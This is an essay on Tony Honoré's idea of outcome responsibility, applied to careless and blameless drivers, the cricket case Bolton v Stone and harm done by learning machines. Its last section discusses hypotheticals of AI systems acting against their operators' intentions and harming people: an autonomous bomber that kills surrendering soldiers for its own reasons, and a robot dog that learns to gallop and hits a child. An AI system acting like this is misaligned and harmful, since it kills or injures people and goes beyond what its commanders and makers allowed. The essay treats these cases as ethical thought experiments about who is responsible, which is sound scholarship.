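# Tony Honoré's outcome responsibility and the question of who answers for harm done by AI

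## The blameless driver: Honoré's account of responsibility for outcomes

Outcome responsibility is the legal philosopher Tony Honoré's term for being answerable for what one's conduct brings about, whether or not one intended it, foresaw it or is to blame. The term comes from a long argument about luck. People judge one another by results, which depend partly on chance, and it is hard to say why anyone should answer for chance. The same difficulty now arises with machines that act with little human instruction, which can injure someone even when nobody who built or used them was careless.

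Honoré (1921–2019) grew up in South Africa, survived severe wounds at El Alamein and taught law at Oxford for about seventy years. With the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart he wrote *Causation in the Law* (1959), a study of how courts decide what caused an outcome. Cameron, Gardner and colleagues (2020) recall in *Tony Honoré* that Hart asked how people's causal contributions bear on their responsibility but refrained from asking why they do. Honoré took up the Why question in the late 1980s. The term "outcome responsibility" dates from the 1985 second edition of *Causation in the Law*. Honoré developed the idea in an article, "Responsibility and Luck" (1988), explained it step by step in a British Academy lecture, *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance* (1998), and collected his essays on it in *Responsibility and Fault* (1999).

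A driver is keeping to the speed limit, has sound brakes and is watching the road. A pedestrian runs out from between two parked cars. The driver brakes at once but still hits and kills the pedestrian.

She is not at fault, because she neither intended harm nor failed to take the care that a reasonable person would take. The family would therefore lose a claim in negligence, which is the legal wrong of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a legal duty to compensate that does not depend on proof of fault, she would have to pay. Honoré's friend and fellow teacher Gardner (2001) shows in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts* that care is irrelevant under a strict rule, although people sometimes think such a rule demands superhuman care. She would owe compensation to anyone she injured, however carefully she drove, and would owe nothing if she drove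 home drunk without hitting anyone.

### Moral luck

In 1976 the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel held a seminar on what they called moral luck, the way moral judgment of people depends on things they did not control. Williams's example was a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams observed that the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. Other people will try to talk him out of this feeling, and they will be right to try, but they would have doubts about a driver who didn't need to be talked out of it. Williams called the feeling agent-regret, the regret a person has about something they themselves did.

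Nagel raised a harder problem in an essay that McCracken and Stanley reprint in *Responsibility and Moral Luck*. He starts from the intuitively plausible condition that people cannot be morally assessed for what is due to factors beyond their control. Suppose the lorry driver had put off having his brakes checked. He will blame himself for a death if a child runs out and dies because of the brakes, but will have only a small lapse to regret if no child does. His lapse is the same in both cases, and he does not control what the child does. Nagel also found luck in the situations people face, in their temperaments, and in the causes that lead them to act. If everything due to luck is excluded, almost nothing is left to judge.

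Nagel wrote that a driver entirely without fault will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for, so this is not yet moral bad luck. McCracken and Stanley nevertheless introduce Nagel's essay with two equally careful drivers, one of whom hits a pedestrian, as an example of moral luck.

There is also some dispute about what Nagel proved. Gardner reads the argument as a reduction to absurdity, in which a general complaint against luck must be confused because moral judgment plainly applies to something. This reading suits a defender of Honoré, but it does not fit Nagel's essay very well. Nagel expressly refused to treat the unacceptable results of the condition of control as a reason to reject it. He thought the paradox was real, and that from the standpoint of control, holding people to account for outcomes "seems irrational as a moral position".

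The same tension exists in law, where luck determines who pays even in a system based on fault. Zipursky, in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*, notes that a negligent driver who injures someone is liable, while one who luckily injures nobody is not.

### Responsible, and not to blame

Honoré separates responsibility for an outcome from blame and from the obligation to pay. If a driver accidentally runs over a person, who dies as a result, Honoré says that she has killed that person and is responsible for the death. Blame and the obligation to pay depend on further conditions, and she may escape both. Some writers hold that blame and criminal liability should never depend on luck. Honoré disagrees, but his account does not depend on their being wrong, because their objection is about what should follow from responsibility. To deny that the driver is responsible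 at all, one would have to say that people only ever do what they try to do.

Three drivers show how the terms come apart.

| | Responsible for a death, in Honoré's sense | At fault | Liable in negligence | Liable under a strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful driver hits and kills a pedestrian | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Careless driver kills a pedestrian through carelessness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
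| Careless driver meets nobody | No, since nobody died | Yes | No | No |

Honoré's account begins by defining an action as an intervention in the world that the agent intends in at least one respect. The driver meant to drive down that street. She did not mean to hit anyone, but one act can have many true descriptions, and the agent need not have intended all of them. Oedipus, for example, killed his father, though he meant only to kill a man in a quarrel. Later interventions by other people limit which consequences of an act count as the agent's.

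Honoré next argues that acting means betting, because people decide what to do without knowing how it will turn out. In his example, a competent motorist who sets off from Oxford for Glasgow will probably get there, but the result also depends on the road, other drivers and luck. The agent takes the credit if things go well and the discredit if they go badly, and can stop betting only by doing very little.

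Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, a paper on harms that people cause blamelessly, reads Honoré as limiting the bet to outcomes that the agent could reasonably have foreseen. The agent need not have foreseen the harm, but must have been in a position to see that something of the sort could happen. Zellentin imagines a woman waiting at traffic lights in a vintage dress. Another driver mistakes her for his long-lost love and causes a terrible crash. Her bet did not include that crash, because she could not reasonably have foreseen it. By contrast, everyone who starts a car knows that cars kill people. Honoré's lecture does not state this condition, but it improves his account, which would otherwise make the woman responsible for the crash.

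Some bodily movements are not bets because they are not actions. Zellentin discusses a driver who has a seizure, loses control of the car and kills pedestrians. Most people would not hold him responsible for what happened during the seizure, but if he had already had such accidents and drove anyway, they would call him reckless. Zellentin borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's distinction between powers of rational agency that fail, as everyone's sometimes do, and powers that something has suspended. A driver whose foot slips off the brake is still acting because his powers have only failed, while a seizure suspends them, so the driver's movements during it are not actions.

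For Honoré, "responsible" means more than "caused it", though a sceptic may suspect otherwise. He accepts that a person can cause harm as a short circuit causes a fire, but points out that nobody can call a short circuit to account. A person can acknowledge what she did, give reasons for it and try to repair it.

In the lecture, responsibility comes primarily from a person's own conduct, and this kind attaches automatically. People can also take on responsibility. Someone who lends a car and promises that it is in good condition is responsible for its condition, even if a fault develops without her knowledge. Society also imposes responsibilities that nobody chose, such as those towards family and community. A person can therefore be responsible for things she did not do. An employer may be vicariously liable, which means legally liable for a wrong done by someone else, in this case an employee.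 Honoré thinks parents whose children break a neighbour's window should pay for the glass, even where the law would not make them. Businesses and states can be responsible in the same ways as individuals.

In Honoré's account, an agent who is responsible for an outcome must accept it as her doing and as open to other people's assessment, even if she is neither to blame nor liable to pay compensation. If the outcome was bad, she has a moral obligation to try to put it right. Someone who unavoidably trips another person, for example, must apologise, help the person up and, if necessary, get them treated. Honoré allows that an acknowledgement and an apology may be enough.

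Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, quotes Honoré's version of the case, in which a pedestrian darts into the road and is hurt purely through his own fault. The driver must stop, send for an ambulance and give what help she can in the meantime. Unless she is wholly insensitive, she will also feel regret and express it. Williams described this kind of regret and distrusted people who never felt it, but Honoré goes further by deriving duties for the driver.

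Adams accepts all of those duties but explains them differently. Any bystander has some reason to help an injured pedestrian. Adams argues that the driver's duty is more stringent because she already had a responsibility to protect others from her driving, and helping the victim extends it. On this view, responsibility without fault is mainly a social relationship based on people's need to count on one another, and causing the harm is only part of it. In *Book Review*, an early review of *Responsibility and Fault*, Budyonny (2000) takes Honoré to hold that intervening in the world is enough by itself to make someone responsible. The two explanations give the same result for the driver, because road users have settled expectations of one another. They could give different results where an activity is too new for such expectations to have formed.

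### The rough with the smooth

Honoré has two main arguments for accepting all this, and the more familiar one is about fairness. People cannot claim responsibility for good outcomes and disclaim it for bad ones. More precisely, whoever controls a situation that may bring benefit or loss is entitled to the benefit and must bear the risk of the loss. Honoré found this principle in the law of sales, property transfers and vicarious liability. He thought philosophers had neglected it because it appeared in these areas of law, although to him it looked like a kind of distributive justice, the fair sharing of benefits and burdens. The driver enjoys the speed and convenience of driving on every day when nothing happens, so she cannot disclaim responsibility for the accident.

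Adams accepts the principle but distrusts the language of betting. In a typical bet one side wins what the other loses, whereas on most days the driver gains and the pedestrian loses nothing. More seriously, a system that forces people into very large bets can be unjust even when the odds are good. This seems right, and it limits what the fairness argument can justify. A lifetime of convenient journeys gives the driver ample reason to stop, help and apologise, but it is much less obviously reason enough to bear a loss that could ruin them.

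Honoré's other argument is about identity. His example is Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president. When the authorities first detained him, Havel wrote what he thought was a cleverly phrased letter asking the public prosecutor for his release. Without meaning to, he came dangerously close to saying what the authorities wanted to hear. They let him go and used the letter to discredit him. For years he blamed the mistake on circumstances. He accepted full responsibility for it only five years later, when he was in detention again, and he described this as recovering the continuity of his own self. Honoré concludes that people's integrity depends on owning what they have done, including what they did not intend.

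Honoré put this more bluntly in his 1988 article, in a passage that Gardner quotes. He argued that if nobody ascribed actions and outcomes to us, we could have no continuing history or character. In his view, there would be bodies with minds attached, which one could label A, B and C, but they would hardly be people.

Havel's case is an imperfect parallel to the blameless driver's, because the driver made no mistake. Havel intended none of the damage, but he did misjudge the letter, and a shrewder man might have written a different one. His example therefore supports responsibility for unintended outcomes, but it leaves open whether people are also responsible when they made no mistake.

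Gardner credits another objection to the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. The death may belong to the driver's life story, as something she will always have done, without belonging to the story of what she did wrong. Gardner replies that nobody can try to avoid hitting pedestrians without supposing that there is a reason not to hit them. Reasons to take care therefore depend on reasons that concern the outcome itself, and anyone who finds reasons of the second kind unintelligible loses the first kind too. Reasons that concern the outcome also persist when nothing more can be done. Gardner describes someone on a clifftop who watches a man drown in the sea below. Because no attempt at rescue would help, the reason to save the man gives the watcher no reason to try, but it still exists, and that is why the scene is horrifying. The driver is in much the same position in the last yard before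 impact.

This explains her horror well. Gardner acknowledges that the argument establishes reasons to succeed but not obligations, and it does not show that she failed in a duty. He thinks the burden of proof now lies with anyone who denies that such reasons could also be obligations. His argument does not need the stronger claim that people would dissolve into bodies labelled A, B and C.

### Capacity, and people who fail more often

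If the driver can be responsible without being to blame, blame must also require something else. It requires fault and, in Honoré's account, general capacity. A person has a general capacity to do something if he usually succeeds when he tries, even if he fails on a given occasion. Honoré's example is a man who can jump a six-foot ditch and has done so before. If he tries today and lands in the water, it is still true that he can jump it. Honoré had made this point as early as 1964, and he uses it to explain what people mean when they say that an offender could have acted differently. They mean that the offender's general capacities did not rule it out, not that he could have done so with exactly the same impulses in exactly the same circumstances, which nobody could establish.

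The capacity that matters for blame is the capacity to reach a rational decision about what to do. Both this capacity and blame come in degrees, but responsibility does not. Suppose a driver whose judgment is badly impaired by illness makes a reckless turn and kills someone. She is as fully responsible for the death as a healthy driver would be, but she deserves less blame. The careful driver has full capacity and still deserves no blame, because she was not at fault.

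Honoré admits that he finds it remarkably hard to explain why low capacity should reduce blame. Responsibility works partly as an incentive, since credit for success and discredit for failure give people a motive to get things right. On that reasoning, society should be hardest on people with impaired judgment, who are often the most likely to do harm. The best he can offer is an analogy with a handicap race. Those people start from behind, and punishing them in full would be like adding weight to the horse that already carries the most.

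The analogy raises a difficulty for the rest of the account, because if life is a race with handicaps and people get credit and discredit by results, the system seems to favour the able over everybody else. Some drivers have slow reactions or poor coordination and hit things more often, though they try as hard as anyone. Honoré called them "shortcomers". Zellentin reports that in 1988 Honoré held that such a system is fair if it is impartial, reciprocal and, over a period, beneficial. A shortcomer can accept that it is impartial but question whether it benefits them.

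Honoré replies that nobody can be sure in advance whether they will get more credit or more discredit. Even those who get more discredit gain some protection, because others have to answer for harming them. A clumsy driver, for example, is also a pedestrian whom other drivers might hit. Honoré says that most people who often go wrong still want others to hold them responsible. Otherwise they would have to think of themselves as objects to which things happen, and they need dignity and self-respect at least as much as anyone.

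The reply about protection is sound, but the skilful driver gets the same protection and bears less of the burden, so it shows only that shortcomers get some benefit. The claim about what they want may well be true of many people, but Honoré gives no evidence for it. Zellentin cites the legal theorist Stephen Perry, who asks why a person's wish to count as fully competent, against the evidence, should justify a general practice of holding people responsible. Zellentin argues that the clumsy should not be the central case, because everybody's capacities sometimes fail and a notion of agency that left this out would not describe human beings.

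Gardner finds Honoré's 1988 optimism about how often ordinary people fail implausible, and he thinks Honoré should have told the objector that the objection changed the subject. The bet was meant to justify letting results count. Whether standards should adjust to each person's abilities is a separate complaint, and Gardner sees nothing unfair in standards that some people cannot meet, apart from special cases such as young children and the seriously mentally ill. He is right that the complaints are distinct. But the shortcomer suffers from the combination of counting results and not adjusting standards, and separating the two complaints does little to help her.

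How much the objection matters depends on what the responsible person has to do. Apologising and calling an ambulance are about as easy for a clumsy driver as for a skilful one, even if she has to do them more often. A duty to pay for every injury would cost her far more, and Honoré's replies don't show that she would get enough in return.

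## When a careful person should pay: the cricket ball case

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered whether a careful defendant should have to pay for an injury. On 9 August 1947 Bessie Stone was standing in the road outside her house in Cheetham Hill, Lancashire, when a batsman at the neighbouring cricket ground hit a ball over the fence and injured her. She sued the committee and members of Cheetham Cricket Club, but not the batsman, for failing to stop balls from leaving the ground.

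The club had played there since about 1864, and the road dated from 1910. The seven-foot fence stood on rising ground, so its top was some 17 feet above the pitch. The ball cleared the fence about 78 yards from the batsman and struck Miss Stone just under 100 yards from him. Two people who had been club members for more than thirty years agreed that the hit was quite exceptional for that ground. A neighbour who lived nearer the pitch said that balls had reached his house or yard five or six times in the last few years, but Lord Porter, one of the five judges, found him vague about the number. Lord Porter put the number of balls hit into the road at six in 38 years.

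The trial judge found for the club, the Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and the House of Lords restored it. Lord Porter accepted that the club knew a ball might leave the ground and hit somebody, but he held that negligence required injury to be probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it, since otherwise nobody could safely fly an aeroplane or drive a car. Lord Reid added that a club should not play on a ground at all if it cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. The decision is still good law. *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021), by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that the High Court reaffirmed it in November 2020 after a lower court had tried to distinguish it.

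Lord Radcliffe agreed with the result but was uneasy about it. He saw nothing unfair in making the club compensate Miss Stone, but the law of negligence was "concerned less with what is fair than with what is culpable", and the club had done nothing culpable. His remark doesn't imply that it would be unfair to leave her uncompensated, since requiring a payment can be fair even when not requiring it would be fair too. Still, it separates the question of whether it is fair to make the club pay from the question of whether the club was at fault. A negligence claim runs the two together, and Honoré's argument for strict liability is about the first, which Lord Radcliffe had to leave aside.

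### From responsibility to payment

The batsman is responsible for the injury in Honoré's sense. He meant to hit the ball, and as Lord Porter observed, a batsman would be glad to hit it out of the ground. "Injuring Miss Stone" is another description of the same act. The club controlled the field, invited visiting teams to use it, and admitted that it was answerable for any negligence by the players. Honoré says in his lecture that people mostly take on responsibility by assuming control of a situation. So the club was also responsible, and it owed Miss Stone at least an apology and some help.

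According to an entry in *The New Oxford Companion to Law*, *Bolton v Stone (1951)*, the club apparently let Miss Stone keep the damages she had won in the Court of Appeal, even though the House of Lords had reversed that judgment and ordered her to pay the club's costs. The club may have felt, like Honoré's parents with the broken window, that it ought to pay regardless of the law, or it may just have been generous.

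Honoré argued for a legal duty in his 1988 article "Responsibility and Luck: The Moral Basis of Strict Liability". He starts from the idea that acting is betting. When Neville Chamberlain signed the Munich agreement with Hitler, he knew that people would judge him by how it turned out. Honoré claims that everyone who acts is in the same position, whether or not they realise it.

A strict rule for cricket clubs would pass Honoré's test of impartiality, since it would apply to any club and any passer-by. Reciprocity and benefit, which he also required, are harder to establish. Most drivers are also pedestrians, but Miss Stone did not expose the cricketers to stray balls. The arrangement looks reciprocal only if one counts everything that people do, so that she would have had to answer to the cricketers if a slate from her roof had fallen on one of them. Whether the club benefited depends on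 what it owed when a ball hit someone. Apologizing every few years is a small burden for decades of cricket, while damages for one very grave injury could close a small club.

These conditions therefore justify holding people responsible better than they justify making them pay. Ewing (2015), in *The Structure of Tort Law, Revisited*, explains this gap using the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's distinction between attributive and substantive responsibility. People are attributively responsible for whatever others may properly judge them by, and substantively responsible for whatever they owe to others. Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries and other civil wrongs, makes people pay only for losses attributable to them. But Ewing argues that attributive responsibility for a loss, though apparently necessary for having to pay, is not sufficient.

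In negligence the extra condition for liability is fault. A strict rule needs a different one, and Honoré's premises suggest special risk, meaning that the activity is unusually dangerous even when done carefully. Someone who blasts rock for profit makes a much bigger bet than someone who walks to work, and mostly stakes other people's safety. On this inference from Honoré, a quarry should pay without proof of fault, but the Cheetham club should pay only if it was at fault, because a ball left its ground only about once in six years.

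The special risk condition would do little to help the neighbours of more dangerous cricket grounds either. If playing on a ground creates a substantial risk, by Lord Reid's reasoning the club should stop, and carrying on would be negligent. The condition matters most where society values a dangerous activity enough to let it continue, as with Lord Porter's examples of aeroplanes and motor cars.

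Without the extra condition, the principle of taking the rough with the smooth would make the club pay, because the members enjoyed the cricket and the club controlled the ground. It would also make a householder pay for any accident that began with something she controlled and benefited from, however unlikely the accident and however large the loss. Few people would accept a rule that wide. Honoré's argument gives a reason for choosing the club over Miss Stone, but it needs a further condition to give a workable rule.

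### Luck in negligence

Honoré argues that negligence law makes people pay for bad luck all the time, in answer to the possible objection that it would be wrong to make the club do so. *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (Keating, 2006) repeats a finding that Honoré had quoted from a 1970 US Department of Transportation study. "Good" drivers in Washington, D.C., defined as those with no accident in the previous five years, still made on average at least nine errors of different kinds in five minutes of driving, or more than a hundred an hour.

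Keating uses the figure to support a story by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Two drivers called Fate and Fortune pass a shoe shop and glance at a sale notice in the window. Fortune looks back at the road and drives on. Fate hits a motorcyclist, who needs a wheelchair for life and sues for $5 million, enough to bankrupt Fate. The two drivers were equally careless, but only Fate owes anything.

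The study makes it hard to believe that the people who lose negligence cases are a distinct class of careless people. Most drivers will at some point do what Fate did. But many of the errors in the study may have been too slight for a court to count as negligence, so it does not show that good drivers are negligent nine times in five minutes.

People can also be liable in negligence without being morally to blame. Courts measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do, and some people cannot meet that standard. Ewing quotes Honoré's remark that people who lack a skill often don't realize they lack it, so they need not be at fault for taking on the task. A careless person must also pay for the whole of a foreseeable kind of injury, even if a hidden weakness in the victim made it far worse than anyone would have expected. In *Culpability and Compensation*, Steel considers it almost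 undeniable that English private law does not require moral culpability to make someone pay compensation. Steel argues that it requires, at most, responsibility for an outcome.

Nagel still saw a difference between negligence and strict liability. As Keating reads him, negligence is defensible because it makes people answer for what luck contributes only if they have contributed something themselves. Keating replies that strict liability also requires a contribution, since it holds people accountable for harm that comes from their own agency. Negligence adds the requirement that the agency be culpable. The Cheetham club contributed by putting on the match. Luck is present under both rules, and the disagreement is over whether the contribution has to be faulty.

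This is a good reply to anyone who objects to strict liability because it depends on luck. It gives no reason to adopt strict liability, though, and someone who dislikes luck enough could reject both rules. Ewing mentions one way to do this, which he takes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. People would pay into an "at-fault pool" in proportion to their culpability, and victims would draw compensation from it. Fate would then pay for a moment's inattention rather than for the life it ruined, and the club would pay nothing.

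### Two parties to one accident

Perry (1992), in *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*, considers when and why a person who injures another owes compensation to that particular victim. One argument he examines is that somebody has to bear the loss, and it is better for the person who caused it to do so than for the victim. Another is that paying for injuries is one of the normal consequences of acting voluntarily. People have used both arguments to defend strict liability and also to defend liability for fault. Honoré draws on both, combining a fair division of losses with a view of what it means to act. Perry finds all the earlier versions of these arguments flawed or incomplete.

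His main difficulty with causation is that accidents have two parties. Miss Stone would not have been hurt if the club had not been playing, or if she had stayed indoors. Honoré's talk of betting makes the problem worse. If everyone who acts is betting, she was betting too when she stepped into the road, and the club could say that she lost her bet.

Honoré's point about later interventions is part of an answer. The batsman hit the ball after Miss Stone had gone outside, so her injury is a consequence of his act and not of hers. He also hit it after the club had opened its ground, but the club had invited people there to bat, so it can hardly treat him as an outsider who broke the chain of causation. This answer works less well for the driver and the pedestrian in the road, who were both still acting when they collided.

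Perry's own account ties responsibility for an outcome to what the agent could have foreseen and avoided. On this test the club is responsible, because it knew that balls sometimes reached the road and could have raised the fence or stopped playing. But a long-standing resident could also have foreseen that a ball might come over, and could have avoided it by keeping out of the road during matches. When both parties meet the test, Perry uses fault to decide between them. He describes his principle of compensation as fault-based, and under it Miss Stone would get nothing from a club that had taken reasonable care.

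Perry is right that causing an injury cannot by itself settle who should pay for it, but it is less clear that the answer must depend on fault. The club organised the matches, benefited from them and could have spread the cost among its members, while Miss Stone was using a public road in the ordinary way. Those differences favour her even though neither side was careless. But they come from Honoré's fairness argument, and someone could accept that the club was responsible for her injury and still think these differences too small to justify making it pay.

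### A duty not to hit anyone

Gardner bases his defence of strict liability on the distinction between obligations to try and obligations to succeed, rather than on the division of losses. Someone with an obligation to try meets it by taking certain steps, whatever happens next, while someone with an obligation to succeed meets it only by bringing about the result, whatever steps they take. A duty of care is an obligation to try. Under strict liability, the club would have an obligation to succeed in not injuring passers-by, and would have broken it when the ball hit Miss Stone.

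The legal theorist Alan Brudner objects that such a rule demands the care of "extreme altruists", people who give no weight to their own interests. A defender of Brudner could say that, even if care is irrelevant under a strict rule, a duty not to injure anyone in practice creates a second duty to take extreme care, because that is the only way to comply. Gardner denies this, because care helps only up to a point. A tightrope walker needs a lot of care, but if she spends all afternoon taking lessons, checking the rope and practising, she will eventually be too tired and anxious to stay up. Someone crossing hot coals should probably not choose his footing at all, since picking a path only slows him down. Overcautious drivers are dangerous in the same way. A duty to succeed could require, at most, care that makes success more likely, and this is often modest.

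The reply works for tightropes but less well for cricket. At Cheetham, the club could have been certain of preventing injuries by not playing. Gardner's examples are about how carefully to do something, not whether to do it at all. If the club had an obligation never to injure a passer-by, it had a strong reason to close the ground, although the judges thought it reasonable to play there. One could reply that the club was free to play as long as it paid for any injuries. That would be a sensible strict rule, but it treats the payment as a cost of playing, whereas Gardner treats it as the consequence of breaking an obligation.

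Gardner offers further support for the idea that people can do wrong without being to blame. In *Strict Liability in Private Law* he points out that having to offer a justification or an excuse is itself an unwelcome moral consequence of acting, and that it can fall on people who turn out to be blameless. The club, for example, had to explain in three courts why it let people play cricket beside a road, and its explanation was a good one. But having to explain an injury is a much lighter burden than having to pay for it.

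Gardner therefore removes an obstacle for Honoré by showing that a duty can be coherent even if careful people can fail to perform it. Whether cricket clubs owe their neighbours such a duty is a separate question, and the answer seems to depend on the considerations of risk and benefit that Gardner's argument was meant to avoid.

### Charging the activity

Keating cites Honoré but argues from different premises. In his view, accident law has to reconcile people's freedom to pursue their aims with their need for physical security, because almost anything worth doing puts somebody else at some risk. A person may rationally accept a danger for the sake of something she values, but it does not follow that she may reasonably impose the same danger on people who do not share her aims and will not share the benefit. For example, a batsman may think a good innings is worth the odd bruise, but that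 alone does not make it reasonable to expose Miss Stone, who was not playing, to injury.

Keating argues from this for enterprise liability, a strict liability that charges accidents to the activity that regularly produces them. Most accidents come from organised activities, and within an activity, which person's act sets off the next one is close to random. Negligence law puts the whole cost on that person. Charging the activity instead reduces the effect of luck. Keating does not think this could be the main purpose of accident law, but he counts it in a rule's favour if the rule spares people needless and crushing losses.

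Such a hit was a freak event at Cheetham, but across all the country's cricket grounds a ball will hit a passer-by every so often, and an insurer could estimate how often and charge each club a small premium. *Six and out?* (Lunney, 2003), a history of the case, points out that the Cheetham club, unlike most defendants in such cases, had no liability insurance. Under a strict rule, the club would therefore have faced a single large bill, which is the kind of loss Keating wants the law to prevent. His argument is much stronger for activities in which nearly everyone is insured.

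Keating and Honoré support strict liability for nearly opposite reasons. Honoré wants people to accept the luck in their own actions, because those actions make them who they are. Keating wants to spread the cost of bad luck so widely that it hardly matters whose action it was. If every club in the country shares the cost of Miss Stone's injury, the payment has little to do with what the Cheetham club did. In *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*, a comment on Keating's later book, Steel (2025) finds Keating's arguments for some strict liability cogent but thinks the case from fairness needs further refinement.

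Once the cost is spread, it is also unclear why only people involved in cricket should share it. Ewing observes that tort law requires judges to be fair between two people and to ignore everyone else. The club may look like the better party to pay when compared with an innocent victim, but compared with the whole of society it is one blameless group that happened to be involved, and anyone who wants to single it out must then justify doing so.

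In New Zealand, a public body called the Accident Compensation Corporation meets the cost of many accidents and protects people from personal liability for them. The philosopher David Enoch thinks such a scheme may lack something, because it gives people less opportunity to take responsibility for what they have done. Voyiakis (2020) disagrees in *Moral Luck, Responsibility, and Systems of Tort Liability*. Voyiakis argues that having caused a death may give the blameless lorry driver reason to explain himself, but is not enough to justify making him pay compensation. A good public scheme may also change what people ought to regard themselves as responsible for, much as a good safety device changes how much care they need to take.

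Honoré's account is compatible with such a scheme. The club could still acknowledge what had happened, apologise to Miss Stone and visit her in hospital while the public fund paid her bills, and for Honoré that might be enough. To show that the club should pay, he would have to explain why payment from the club is better than payment from the fund. The claim that the injury was the club's doing is part of that explanation, but it doesn't settle whether Miss Stone has any reason to care who pays.

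## The autonomous weapon: is nobody responsible?

The Cheetham club disputed whether it had to pay Miss Stone, but it never denied putting on the match. When a machine that runs by itself injures someone, it is less obvious that any person did it. Philosophers call this worry the responsibility gap: a machine causes harm and someone ought to be responsible, but no person meets the conditions for responsibility.

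The argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has three steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it and knows enough to foresee what it will do.
2. If a machine learns while in use, its makers and operators can neither control nor foresee some of what it does.
3. Therefore no maker or operator is responsible for those things.

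To conclude that nobody at all is responsible, one must add that the machine isn't responsible either.

Matthias bases the requirement of control on ordinary practice. The operator answers for a machine if it works as the manufacturer specified, and otherwise the manufacturer does. The operator has control of the machine because she can learn from the manual what it will do. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, he thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

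Learning machines weaken control further. A conventional programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct a mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only test how it behaves. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while in use, which makes errors unavoidable. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's toy dog AIBO that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the toy on. Abungu (2026) similarly describes modern deep learning systems as capable of causing harm that no human explicitly foresaw.

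### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in its orders. The weapon had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that killing them would frighten others. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Whom should a court try here?

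Sparrow thinks it would be fair to hold the programmers responsible only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes over the responsibility. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares holding them responsible for those choices to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

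The commanding officer looks like a better candidate. When an artillery shell lands off target, armies hold the officer responsible because he accepted that risk by firing. Sparrow allows that the same reasoning may apply to weapons that are merely unpredictable. But an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and its orders influence the choice without determining it. Sparrow argues that the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible.

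The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that a morally responsible agent can properly be praised or blamed, and therefore rewarded or punished. Punishment, on his account, must make the offender suffer in a way that could move other people. For a machine to qualify, people would have to feel that punishing the wrong one by mistake did it a serious injustice. Sparrow thought no existing or planned weapon came close to meeting these conditions.

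He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and understand too little to deserve punishment. When such a weapon kills, he argues, either nobody answers to the victims or the officer is punished for something he could not control. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the people killed in it.

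### Answering for a death without deserving punishment

On Honoré's account, responsibility for an outcome does not require control over it. If it did, the blameless driver would not be responsible for the pedestrian's death. Honoré's lecture does not discuss autonomous machines, but on its premises the officer is in a similar position. He meant to send the weapon out, he did so without knowing what would happen, and he must accept the result as his doing.

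The same reasoning applies to the manufacturer. In a note to the lecture, Honoré quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who takes responsibility for anything he makes and then inflicts on the public. Honoré adds that a seller who did not make the thing is also responsible for inflicting it on the public.

Blame, unlike outcome responsibility, requires fault, and Honoré accepts that punishment should be in proportion to blame. If the officer had good reason to trust the weapon, Honoré would have to agree with Sparrow that punishing him is unjust. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) define the responsibility gap as the difference between being involved in causing an outcome and having the robust control that makes someone morally accountable for it. Outcome responsibility lies between those two, so on Honoré's account there is a gap in blame but not in responsibility.

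Matthias's argument requires the wider responsibility gap. He counts a person as responsible if she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or if she is a proper target of attitudes such as resentment, and he mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. Honoré's reply works against a claim this wide. AIBO's manufacturer can explain why it sold a toy that could change its own gait, and a strict liability rule could make it pay even though nobody foresaw the gallop. Matthias also discusses a lift that learns and strands an executive, and he accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but for Honoré it is much the same, because an act includes its unintended results.

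Sparrow's question about whom to try concerns a narrower gap. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls it the objection that there is no appropriate subject of punishment, and Honoré cannot supply one. But Sparrow is concerned with more than punishment. He says that an army which kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A blameless officer can accept responsibility and tell the relatives why he used the weapon. He may be unable to tell them why it bombed these men after they had surrendered, which is probably what they most want to know. Honoré's account therefore gives the relatives someone who must answer them, but it can't guarantee a full answer.

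Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, try to close the gap in blame as well. They define a morally responsible person as a candidate for praise or punishment, though the person may receive neither. Their example is an epileptic driver who, like Zellentin's reckless one, knew he might have a seizure and drove anyway. Few people would excuse him for injuring a cyclist, although he had no control of the car at the time. Similarly, a commander knows that an autonomous weapon may kill civilians, even if he cannot tell when or whom.

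They are right that people can be responsible without control, but the example does not settle who deserves blame. The epileptic driver seems blameworthy because it is careless to drive with a known risk of seizures. The blameless driver also knows that cars kill, yet hardly anyone would consider her a candidate for punishment. Whether someone deserves blame for knowingly taking a risk depends on whether the risk was reasonable.

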